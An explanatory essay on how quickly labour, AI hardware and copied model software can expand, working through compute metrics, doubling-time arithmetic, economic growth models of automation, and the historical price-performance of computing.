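# How fast skilled labour, hardware manufacturing and copied software can expand in an AI build-out

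## What it means for an input to expand rapidly

An input, or factor of production, is anything people use to produce output, such as a surveyor's working day, a lathe or a program that checks invoices. An economy's output can grow only as fast as people get more inputs or use them better, and the supply of skilled people grows slowly. AI may ease this limit, because an AI system that does a person's work consists of hardware, which factories can produce, and software, which anyone with the file can copy. Skilled labour, hardware and copied software expand by different means and at very different speeds.

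A company that designs bridges and wants ten times as much engineering done can hire more engineers, buy machines that help its current engineers do more work, or run more copies of an AI model that does the calculations. Running more copies looks almost instant, since nobody has to train or build anything, but the company can only do this until it runs out of computers to run them on.

In this comparison, labour means trained people. Hardware includes AI chips, the data centres that house them, the power plants that supply them, and robots, and much of it is ordinary industrial goods. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a 2026 calculation by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, a server with eight AI chips costs about $275,000, or about $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power equipment and networking. A humanoid robot needs roughly what a car needs: steel,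 aluminium, copper, plastics and electronics. It also needs computing power to direct it, so every automated worker in the calculation, whether at a desk or on a factory floor, uses part of a data centre's capacity.

The software is a set of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, saved as files. Economists describe ideas as non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. An interview on the podcast Hear This Idea (2024) treats this as the key property of ideas. Weights are also non-rival, but to use them, somebody has to load them onto chips and keep them there while the model runs. Running a trained model is called inference, and one model at work on one task is a copy, or running instance. Each copy occupies compute, the computing power available for training or running AI systems, for as long as it runs. So the bridge company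 can duplicate the file for almost nothing, but the number of copies it can have at work still depends on hardware.

An input is accumulable if people can increase its stock by reinvesting output. Machines are the standard example, since a factory can make equipment for more factories. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that labour used to be accumulable too: over most of the past 10,000 years, more output led to more people, who produced more output. That link broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output rose. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, describes labour in *Explosive Growth from AI* as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow in line with the economy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts the old constraint this way: "you cannot manufacture new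 workers." AI systems able to replace workers would remove this exception, though Epoch AI's article notes that other bottlenecks might then appear.

An accumulable input can still expand slowly. Power plants are accumulable, but Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double even in an investment boom set off by full automation (the assumption that machines can do every task needed for production).

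Output can grow slowly even when one input grows fast, because many inputs are complementary, meaning that each is of little use without the other. If the grid cannot supply enough power, chips sit in warehouses, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* points out, and the supply of chips grows only as fast as the slowest step in a long manufacturing chain. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* makes the point more generally: growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." If a licensed engineer has to sign off every bridge, a hundred copies of a model producing designs will mostly add to the designs awaiting approval. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution; when it is below 1, the scarcer input holds output back.

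### Counting compute

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100-equivalents, because one chip can do several times the work of another. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations, which use numbers stored at 8-bit precision, because developers now widely use that precision both to train and to run models. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's older A100 counts for a little under a third of an H100 and its recent B300 for about two and a half,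 roughly eight times as much as the A100.

The measured growth rate depends on the unit. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled, from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the company's compute, measured in H100-equivalents, roughly quadrupled over the same year, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

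H100-equivalents compare chips by their rated computing power, but how quickly a chip does real work also depends on its memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Jason Li reported on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. H100-equivalents therefore probably miss part of the growth in how many AI workers the world's chips could run.

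### Stocks, flows and doubling times

A stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, and a flow is the amount added over a period. The stock can grow quickly while the flow stays constant. For example, if the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and factories added 10 million every year, the stock would rise by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. Epoch AI has also published a growth figure of 3.3× a year since 2022 that is labelled as total computing capacity, but it comes from fitting a trend to quarterly sales, which are a flow.

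Chip sellers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Lead time, the delay between deciding to expand an input and having it in use, matters more when the input is growing faster, because a larger share of everything ever made is not yet in use.

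The annual growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. A factor of 2.5× means 150% growth (not 250%). For a quantity that grows at a steady rate, the time it takes to double follows from the factor:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The formula works because ln(factor) / ln 2 is the number of doublings in a year. At 3.3× a year, the doubling time is about 7 months. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for the growth of quarterly additions since 2024 is 2.5× a year, which gives a doubling time of about 9 months.

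Some papers instead give a continuous growth rate, the g in e^(gt), where t is time in years. The annual growth factor is e (about 2.718) raised to the power g, so g is the natural logarithm of that factor. The doubling time in years is ln 2 / g. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses continuous rates for what economists call the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if all its output is reinvested. One of its central results is 0.59 per year, which means the economy grows by a factor of 1.80 each year and doubles in about 14 months. Misreading 0.59 as 59% annual growth would give a doubling time of 18 months. The error is proportionally larger at higher rates. The same calculation's higher figure, 0.95 per year, is an annual factor of 2.59 and a doubling time of 9 months, but reading it as 95% annual growth would give more than a year.

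| Annual growth factor | Growth per year | Continuous rate (per year) | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02× | 2% | 0.02 | 35 years | 116 years |
| 1.58× | 58% | 0.46 | 18 months | 5.0 years |
| 1.80× | 80% | 0.59 | 14 months | 3.9 years |
| 2.5× | 150% | 0.92 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 3.3× | 230% | 1.19 | 7 months | 1.9 years |

The top row is for scale. According to Davidson, income per head in the United States has grown about 2% a year for 150 years.

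When a quantity is the product of two others, their growth factors multiply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in the leading machines rose 1.6× a year and the performance of each chip also rose 1.6× a year. Together that makes about 2.5× a year, a doubling every nine months. (Continuous rates add instead: 0.47 plus 0.47 is 0.94.)

Small differences in an annual growth factor compound into large ones. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3× a year has a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1×, which corresponds to doubling times of about eight and six months. Over five years, a quantity would grow about 140-fold at the lower rate and more than 1,100-fold at the higher one.

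### Now, at most, and for how long

"How fast can hardware grow?" can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different questions. It can mean how fast the stock is growing now, which records show. It can mean how fast the stock could grow if everyone tried, which has to be calculated and depends on what the calculation holds fixed. Or it can mean how long the growth could last, which depends on what runs out.

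The discussion beneath *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* confused the first two meanings. A commenter thought chip production would probably be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's physical capital every year. The reply said the calculation concerned only how fast things could grow with today's technology once people had rearranged the economy for growth, not how fast they grow given what exists today. The calculation can be right about that and still be a poor guide to next year, when the chip factories will mostly be the ones that exist now. A claim about how fast something could grow may also assume technology nobody has. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers robots that, with advanced technology, reproduce as quickly as fruit flies.

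An input can be growing rapidly and still be able to keep up that pace for only a few more years. Spending on AI chips and data centres was on course in 2026 for about $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product, according to Epoch AI, and the largest cloud companies were raising theirs by about 70% a year. If total spending grew at that rate while the world economy stayed the same size, it would equal gross world product in under nine years, so the growth will slow before then.

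### Why one firm can outgrow the economy

The bridge company can multiply its engineering staff by ten if it pays enough. Most of the new staff will come from other employers, so hiring them doesn't immediately increase the number of engineers in the world. Compute can change hands in the same way. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal increased Anthropic's compute without adding to the world's total. Renting is the normal arrangement, and Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

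Outside investment has a similar effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that the stock of robots could grow faster than robots pay for themselves, since investors would pour capital into anything with so high a return, and the limit would then be how fast factories can build them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this with a small automated sector that reinvests all its output and also receives investment from the rest of the economy. If the sector's capital is K, reinvestment alone makes K grow at a rate g, and outsiders add a fixed amount I each year, then its growth rate is g + I/K. With g at 0.59 and annual outside investment equal to the sector's initial capital, the sector initially grows at 1.59 per year, a pace that would multiply its capital almost fivefold in a year. Once K is ten times larger, the same investment adds only 0.1, so the rate is 0.69,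 and it continues to fall toward g as K grows, whatever the fixed amount outsiders invest each year.

A single buyer can get more of an input at the going price, but all buyers cannot do so at once. Binder expects a rush to automate to begin with investors outbidding one another for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Something similar was already happening in the market for compute by May 2026, when the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. Records for single sites, like figures for single firms, may not reflect growth in the total supply. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but several companies have held that record in turn, and a company can set it by putting chips at one site that would otherwise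 have gone to several.

A firm's compute can grow faster than the world's only for a limited time. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their combined share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. After about five and a half years they would have all of it, and from then on their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

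## Growth models in which workers can be built or copied

Economists work out how fast inputs can grow across a whole economy using growth models, which are small sets of equations that relate output to inputs and inputs to past output. Davidson looked at the models economists use to project world output to 2100. In all of them, capital grows because people reinvest output, but the modellers set labour from outside the model, often using United Nations population projections. This is reasonable because extra output still buys more machines but no longer leads to more workers.

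### Why more machines are not enough

A common equation for output is

Y = A·K^0.4·L^0.6

Y is output per year, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, and A is productivity, meaning how much output people get from given inputs. Each exponent shows how strongly output responds to that input, so 1% more capital raises output by about 0.4%. If people double capital alone, for example by building a second factory and spreading the same workers over both, output rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.32. If they also double labour, so that the second factory has its own workers, output rises by a factor of 2^0.4 × 2^0.6 = 2.

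Ten times the capital with the same workforce gives only 2.5 times the output, while ten times as many machines wear out each year. Replacing them eventually takes everything people save, and capital stops growing. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that rich countries have kept growing because labour is the scarce input, so the most profitable inventions are those that make each worker more productive. Such inventions have added about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

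### Letting machines supply the labour

Now suppose machines can do every job. People can divide new machinery between equipment and machine workers in a fixed proportion, so that K and L double together and output doubles with them. Since both now come out of output, they can count as a single stock, K, and the equation becomes

Y = A·K

Economists keep the letter A, but here it means output per unit of capital per year. Trammell and Korinek describe it as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. If people reinvest a share s of output, and a share δ of the stock wears out each year, capital grows by sAK − δK a year. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

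g = s·A − δ

Output is proportional to capital, so output also grows at rate g. No term on the right-hand side shrinks as K grows, so growth can continue without new inventions.

It need not be fast, though. If capital is worth three years of output (A = 0.33), people reinvest 20% of output and 5% of the stock wears out each year, g is about 0.017 per year and the economy takes some 42 years to double. With A = 1 and half of output reinvested, g is 0.45 and doubling takes 18 months. So the speed depends mostly on how much a given amount of machinery can produce. (If people reinvest everything, s = 1 and g is the von Neumann growth rate, which researchers can estimate from records of what industries buy from one another.)

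*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates the most an AI worker can cost if the economy is to grow 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth. With a US capital stock of $70 trillion, a workforce of 165 million and an exponent of 0.7 on labour, the limit is $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. The paper bases the actual cost on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. At the chip prices of the time, that much computing cost about $15,000 per worker, low enough for an economy that saves 20% of its output to reach the threshold.

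Erdil and Besiroglu's margin is smaller than it looks. They assume an H100 performs about 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly twice the rating Epoch AI uses. Halving the speed doubles the cost per worker to $30,000 and raises the required saving rate to about 32%. If each worker needed 10^16 operations per second, a figure from the upper part of Carlsmith's range, the economy would have to save everything. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies and any rise in chip prices from everyone buying at once. However, they expect the price of computing to keep halving about every two and a half years, which would bring the cost of even a $150,000 worker below $10,000 in a decade.

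### Hanson's estimate

The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar calculation in 2001. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, separates computers from other capital because their price falls so much faster. In his simplest model, steady growth is

g = (a + α·n + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology (0.01 per year), n is population growth (0.015 per year), and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper (0.35 per year, which halves their price every two years). The exponents are α for labour (0.25), β for ordinary capital (0.5) and γ for computers (0.02). With these values the economy grows at 0.043 per year and doubles every 16 years. Once computers can do people's jobs, labour's exponent is added to that of computers, so α falls to 0 and γ rises to 0.27. Growth then rises to 0.45 per year, a doubling every 18 months.

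A quarter of production used to depend on an input that grows 1.5% a year, and now depends on one whose price falls by about 30% a year, so growth rises to roughly the pace at which computing improves. If computers get cheaper at the slower rate that Erdil and Besiroglu use, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.37 per year and a doubling time of 23 months.

Hanson chose his values to be conservative, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising the exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time from 18 months to under six months, because the denominator gets close to zero. If people keep some jobs for themselves, with an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time lengthens to 27 months. The model also assumes that capital never wears out and takes no time to produce or put to work. These assumptions may be acceptable for finding the long-run growth rate, but they leave out lead times.

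### When people were accumulable

Davidson instead bases the case for fast growth on history. World output took thousands of years to go from 0.03% growth a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. The explanation he finds most useful starts from ideas being non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. An economy that doubles its people and capital can copy every factory and double its output. But twice as many people also have more ideas, which every factory can use, so output more than doubles. As long as extra output led to more people, growth kept getting faster.

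One model of this kind, which Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to data going back to 10,000 BCE, gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of 30% growth. But it overpredicts growth since 1960. Davidson attributes this error to the fall in birth rates known as the demographic transition, because in the model more output still leads to more people. With AI workers, more output would again lead to more workers. When Davidson anchored the projection to recent growth, the projected date for explosive growth was about 40 years later.

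The ancient figures are very uncertain, and most papers on long-run growth describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution rather than steady acceleration. Davidson cites a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer in support of acceleration. Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another, from Flinders Island to Eurasia, and found that their ranking by level of technology in 1500 CE exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120, but larger regions differ from smaller ones in many ways besides population, so the evidence is only suggestive.

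In his conclusion, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%, based on a more than 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. The outline of one of his appendices gives about 30% overall, so his estimate is loose.

### What might stop it

Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even". They judge most of the objections they examine unlikely to prevent it.

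One objection is that another input would stay scarce once labour stopped being scarce. The counterargument is that energy and land leave room for at least a hundredfold expansion, since sunlight supplies about a thousand times the energy people use and built-up land covers only 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million habitable square kilometres. Trammell and Korinek calculate how a fixed input affects growth even before it runs out. If land and other natural resources receive 5% of income and every other input can be accumulated, output grows 20 times as fast as technology (1 divided by 0.05), compared with about 1.5 times today. With technology improving 1% a year, output would grow 20% a year instead of 1.5%. A fixed input of that size still allows a very large increase in growth but stops it from accelerating without limit, and in this calculation growth stays below 30% a year.

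Physical capital could also be a bottleneck if people can't build it fast enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that investment delays would not prevent explosive growth if the world could expand its physical capital by 30% a year. They cite China, which sustained about 10% annual growth and reached about 15% at its peak, and consider doubling that peak rate feasible with AI helping to build. That is plausible, but China was installing technology that richer countries had already developed, and it could trade with a much larger world economy.

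The other objections are that AI might take over work only partly or slowly. Governments might restrict AI, though Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that they could keep such limits in place worldwide for decades, given the incentive to drop them. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and smugglers defeated both bans. AI might also prove too unreliable to leave unsupervised, or some tasks might take far more computing to automate than others. On the last point, Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between AI's first large economic effects and full automation.

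They can call each of these objections "unlikely" to succeed and still give only even odds, because several unlikely obstacles can add up and AI able to do the work might not arrive this century. They also note that any such forecast uses growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### Things that act and things that give instructions

The Polish economist Jakub Growiec and his co-authors divide inputs into hardware and software, rather than into people and machines as in the models so far. All production, they point out, takes some physical action and some instructions for carrying it out. They call whatever performs the action hardware, which includes muscles and cranes, and whatever gives the instructions software, which includes human thought and computer programs. Inputs in the same group can often replace each other. For example, a crane can lift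 what a team of labourers used to lift, and a program can do a clerk's sums. Replacing one group with the other is much harder, since extra drawings, for instance, can't do the physical work of pouring concrete.

"Hardware" and "software" have broader meanings here than elsewhere in this comparison. A structural engineer and an AI model that does structural calculations both count as software, because both supply instructions and one can substitute for the other. An excavator, a humanoid robot and a builder's arms all count as hardware. Chips are a special case because they are physical machines that contribute instructions.

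Machines may replace human thinking and human physical work at very different speeds. If AI replaces only the thinking, instructions can grow as fast as compute, while physical action grows only as fast as people can build ordinary machinery. Suppose instructions triple every year and machinery grows by 10% a year. In work that needs a good deal of both, output will soon be growing at little more than 10% a year. The formula g = s·A − δ applies to the whole economy only if robots do the physical work and AI directs them. Output could grow much faster in work that is nearly all instructions, such as writing programs or proving theorems, at least until that work needed a laboratory or a customer.

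### Automating production and automating research

Research consists mostly of instructions, and AI may take it over before factory work. Trammell and Korinek therefore ask what happens if machines do production, research or both.

In nearly every version of the model, automating production is enough by itself to raise growth greatly, because machines can then make more machines. If people also keep improving the machines, the growth rate itself rises. For example, the number of robots doubles in the first year, triples in the second, and so on.

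Automating research alone has a less certain effect. Trammell and Korinek use a standard equation for technological progress:

growth of technology ∝ R^λ / A^β

R is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers, who partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research effort. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year and the ratio is 1/3, technology improves by 1% a year in the long run.

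Suppose machines do all the research but production still needs people. Better technology raises output, and some of that output buys more machine researchers. If 1% more research improves technology by 1/3 of a percent, the ratio is 1/3. A 1% improvement in technology then pays for 1% more research, which adds another 1/3 of a percent, then 1/9, and so on. The gains shrink each round and total 1.5%, including the initial 1%. If the ratio were above 1, each round would be larger than the last and growth would accelerate.

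Estimates of the ratio differ greatly between fields. Trammell and Korinek draw them from several studies:

| Field of research | Returns to research effort (λ/β) | Effect of automating all research in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | about 1/3 | Extra growth dies out |
| Economy-wide, allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability | about 3/5 | Extra growth dies out |
| AI software | above 1 | Growth accelerates |
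| Semiconductors | about 5 | Growth accelerates |

The second row reflects a possible advantage of copying. As more people have gone into research, their average ability may have fallen, whereas a company can make every copy from its best model. The semiconductor figure of 5 comes from comparing growth in chip efficiency with growth in the research workforce, which was a fifth as fast. It is probably too high, because it assumes that chip designers got no help from advances in other industries, and they surely got some. The software figure has a similar weakness. The computing needed to reach a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, faster than the number of researchers has grown. The estimate attributes all of that progress to the researchers, but they also had rapidly growing amounts of compute for experiments.

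Even a ratio of 1/3 would allow a burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months, and research effort could grow at the same pace for years before the need for people to build the chips slowed it. But extra virtual researchers would soon add little if they need experience from factories and users, or have to wait for one experiment to finish before planning the next.

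If machines also carry out production, growth accelerates under much weaker conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu find that with an economy-wide ratio of 0.32, it is enough that doubling all machinery multiplies output by about 1.6.

### Research fields that help one another

A single ratio for the whole economy does not show that progress in one field can speed up another. Better AI software lets the same chips run more virtual researchers, some of whom can design better chips, which run still more researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) models a network of research sectors that speed one another up in this way. It adds a second loop through the economy, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are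 strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

A simplified version with three kinds of research shows how the pieces add up. Let the number of virtual researchers depend on how many chips there are, how good the chips are and how efficient the software is. Growth then accelerates if

a_S·r_S + a_H·r_H + a_G·r_G / (1 − α) > 1

Each r measures the returns to research effort in a field, and each a is the share of that field's research tasks that machines do. S stands for software, H for chips and G for everything else. α is the exponent on capital in the production equation, and the last term is divided by 1 − α because extra output also buys ordinary machinery, which raises output again.

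With α = 0.4 and the ratios in the table, automating 5% of chip research adds 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, to the left-hand side. Automating 5% of all other research adds less than 0.03. If machines also do all the software research, the software ratio then needs to exceed only about 0.72, instead of the 1 it would have to exceed without these contributions. At a ratio of 5, automating just over 20% of chip research would be enough on its own. If the true ratio is 2, it would take just over 50%.

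When Davidson and colleagues simulate their full model, calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. A singularity here is the point at which the model's output becomes infinite. No real economy can reach that point, so the result means that growth accelerates until something the model leaves out stops it. Automating 5% is enough in this simulation, but other assumptions would give a different figure. They also find that the result holds even if machines can't yet do some tasks, provided that automation spreads to those tasks fast enough.

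The condition shows whether growth accelerates, but not how soon. A better program improves every chip that runs it as soon as it is copied, while a better chip design improves only the chips made after factories retool for it. Hardware research has a larger effect per unit of effort, but the effect takes longer to arrive, and six years allows for few generations of chips.

In GATE, a simulation that Erdil, Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI published in 2025, the spread of automation depends on hardware. Investors buy compute, more compute lets AI do more tasks, and the resulting output pays for more compute. The model includes costs of expanding investment quickly, so the stock of chips can't jump suddenly. According to Trammell and Korinek, models of this type predict nearly complete automation of research within several years and rapid growth after that. They also note that the calibrations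 are partly speculative. The main speculative element is the amount of compute that full automation requires, which nobody has been able to observe.

### The case for a small effect

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu starts from tasks that AI could already do. He estimates that about 20% of the US economy's tasks, by value, are exposed to AI, and that businesses will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with AI tools for writing and customer service suggested labour savings that would cut the cost of a task by about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a rise in productivity of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowers the total to about 0.53%, because tasks outside the experiments will probably be harder for AI.

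Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, and applying AI to more tasks wouldn't by itself close the gap between his estimate and the models that predict explosive growth. If AI cut costs by 14% in every task in the economy, productivity would rise by roughly 14% and then stop rising. In the equation Y = A·K^0.4·L^0.6, Acemoglu's AI slightly raises productivity (A) and leaves labour (L) unchanged. In the explosive-growth models, people can build more L. The two camps disagree about whether machines will go from helping workers to replacing them in practically all the work that matters, including research.

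Partial automation has a less drastic effect. In a model that Trammell and Korinek take from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Each time automation halves the number of tasks that need people, the number of people available for each remaining task doubles. Output rises, but labour remains the scarce input, as it did when machines took over other tasks in the 20th century. Davidson likewise concludes from the model that automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a while, and that growth stays high only if automation continues or reaches the last task.

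Economic statistics have so far been closer to Acemoglu's forecast. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek report that growth was not rising, that information technology's share of capital was not rising sharply, and that language models had brought only modest productivity gains. They also found little sign of a machine-led boom in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment. But if research is automated first, their models predict very little warning in such figures. Acemoglu's 4.6% is also a forecast of what businesses will do with AI by 2034, based on tools from the early 2020s that helped people write and answer customers, so it has little bearing on systems that can do a whole job unaided.

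## The historical growth of computing power

Growth models such as Hanson's require an assumption about how fast computers get cheaper. Hanson assumed that their price would halve every two years. Economists can check such assumptions against records that go back to the mechanical calculators of the nineteenth century, but these records cover three different quantities that people often confuse.

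Moore's law describes growth in the number of components that fit on a chip. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Price-performance is how much computing a dollar buys. Total installed capacity is how much computing all the world's machines could do at full speed. If a new chip has twice as many components but costs twice as much, Moore's law has held, but price-performance may not have improved.

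Total computing capacity grows when performance per dollar improves and when people spend more, and the two growth factors multiply. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Performance per dollar is growing about 1.5× a year, so spending must be growing about 1.7× a year.

### From clerks to microprocessors

The Yale economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest series on price-performance. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compares 253 devices, from abacuses and adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. It measures computer power relative to a person calculating by hand. One unit is the power of someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

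Nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War could only add, so Nordhaus compared early devices by how fast they added. Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, reported in 1909 that a clerk with a machine took a minute and a half to do sums that took nine minutes by hand. Nordhaus's evidence on the abacus includes a 1946 contest in Tokyo, in which a Japanese champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan. He estimates that the champion was about four and a half times as fast as someone calculating by hand, but that users with the lowest grade of abacus licence were only 10% faster.

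For computers built between the Second World War and about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula that also accounts for memory and the time spent on input and output. For later machines, he used scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs for jobs such as compressing files, playing chess and simulating crashes. He joined all these measures into one index. To get the cost of a calculation, he spread each machine's price over its working life and added running costs.

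An index linked together in so many places could accumulate a large error over 150 years. As a check, a colleague had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was about 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion, though the test covered only arithmetic. The figures for machines before 1945 are much rougher, and some estimates of their speed differ by a factor of three.

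Nordhaus found that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people did it by hand, depending on the measure. Machines had become about 2 trillion times as fast, and the cost of a calculation had fallen by a factor of about 7 trillion in constant dollars and about 73 trillion relative to wages.

Almost all of this growth happened after the Second World War. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as good as a skilled clerk. Then engineers replaced gears with relays and vacuum tubes, and began to store programs in the machine's memory. A statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, although it can't rule out the years on either side. An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), gives average growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The 2007 paper gives a continuous rate of 45%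 a year since 1945, which is equivalent to 57% more computing per dollar each year.

The pace also varied widely between decades. *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, by the Cambridge economists Coyle and Hampton (2023), extended the series to 2022 with data on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and GPUs, the graphics chips that AI developers later adopted. Its growth rates are in base-10 logarithms, so "19.5%" for CPUs from 2000 to 2005 means 57% more computing per dollar each year. The table below converts these rates and Nordhaus's into ordinary annual growth, and adds Epoch AI's figure for recent AI chips.

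| Period | Hardware | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | Calculators | under 1% | over 100 |
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 57% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 53% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 44% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 24% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 110% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 84% | 1.1 |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 23% | 3.4 |
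| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 3% | about 21 |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 39% | 2.1 |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 21% | 3.7 |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 49% | 1.7 |

Moore's law is a poor guide to these figures. Computing was already improving quickly before chips existed. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001, performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply. After 2005, CPUs fell behind it.

CPU improvement slowed because of heat. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling, so a chip could hold twice as many without running hotter. When that ended, clock speeds stalled and chipmakers added more processor cores instead, which speed up only work that can be split among them. The 3% for 2015–2022 is an average over four benchmarks, one of which got worse while the other three improved by about 6% to 12.5% a year.

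### Price-performance of AI chips

Graphics chips do thousands of simple calculations in parallel, and AI models consist largely of such calculations. The best current estimate of growth in these chips' performance per dollar is Epoch AI's 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI divided the combined rated performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the three-year trend depends heavily on one change of product.

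Longer comparisons give similar or somewhat lower rates. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but does 200 times the work, so it does 37 times as much work per dollar. That is also a gain of about 49% a year over the nine years to 2025. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted trends to the company's data centre chips from 2007 to 2025 and found that performance per dollar rose 41% a year for 16-bit calculations and 31% a year for 32-bit calculations, before adjusting for inflation.

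MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates the cost at different times of 10^26 operations, roughly the amount needed to train a frontier AI model. On ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, they would have cost about 9 billion trillion of today's dollars. On the Titan supercomputer in 2012 they would have cost $12 billion, and in 2026 they cost about $105 million. Computing per dollar therefore grew about 51% a year up to 2012 and has grown about 40% a year since. These rates are based on single machines and on guesses about how much of the time each machine did useful work, but they are close to the other estimates.

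### Exponential, or faster than exponential?

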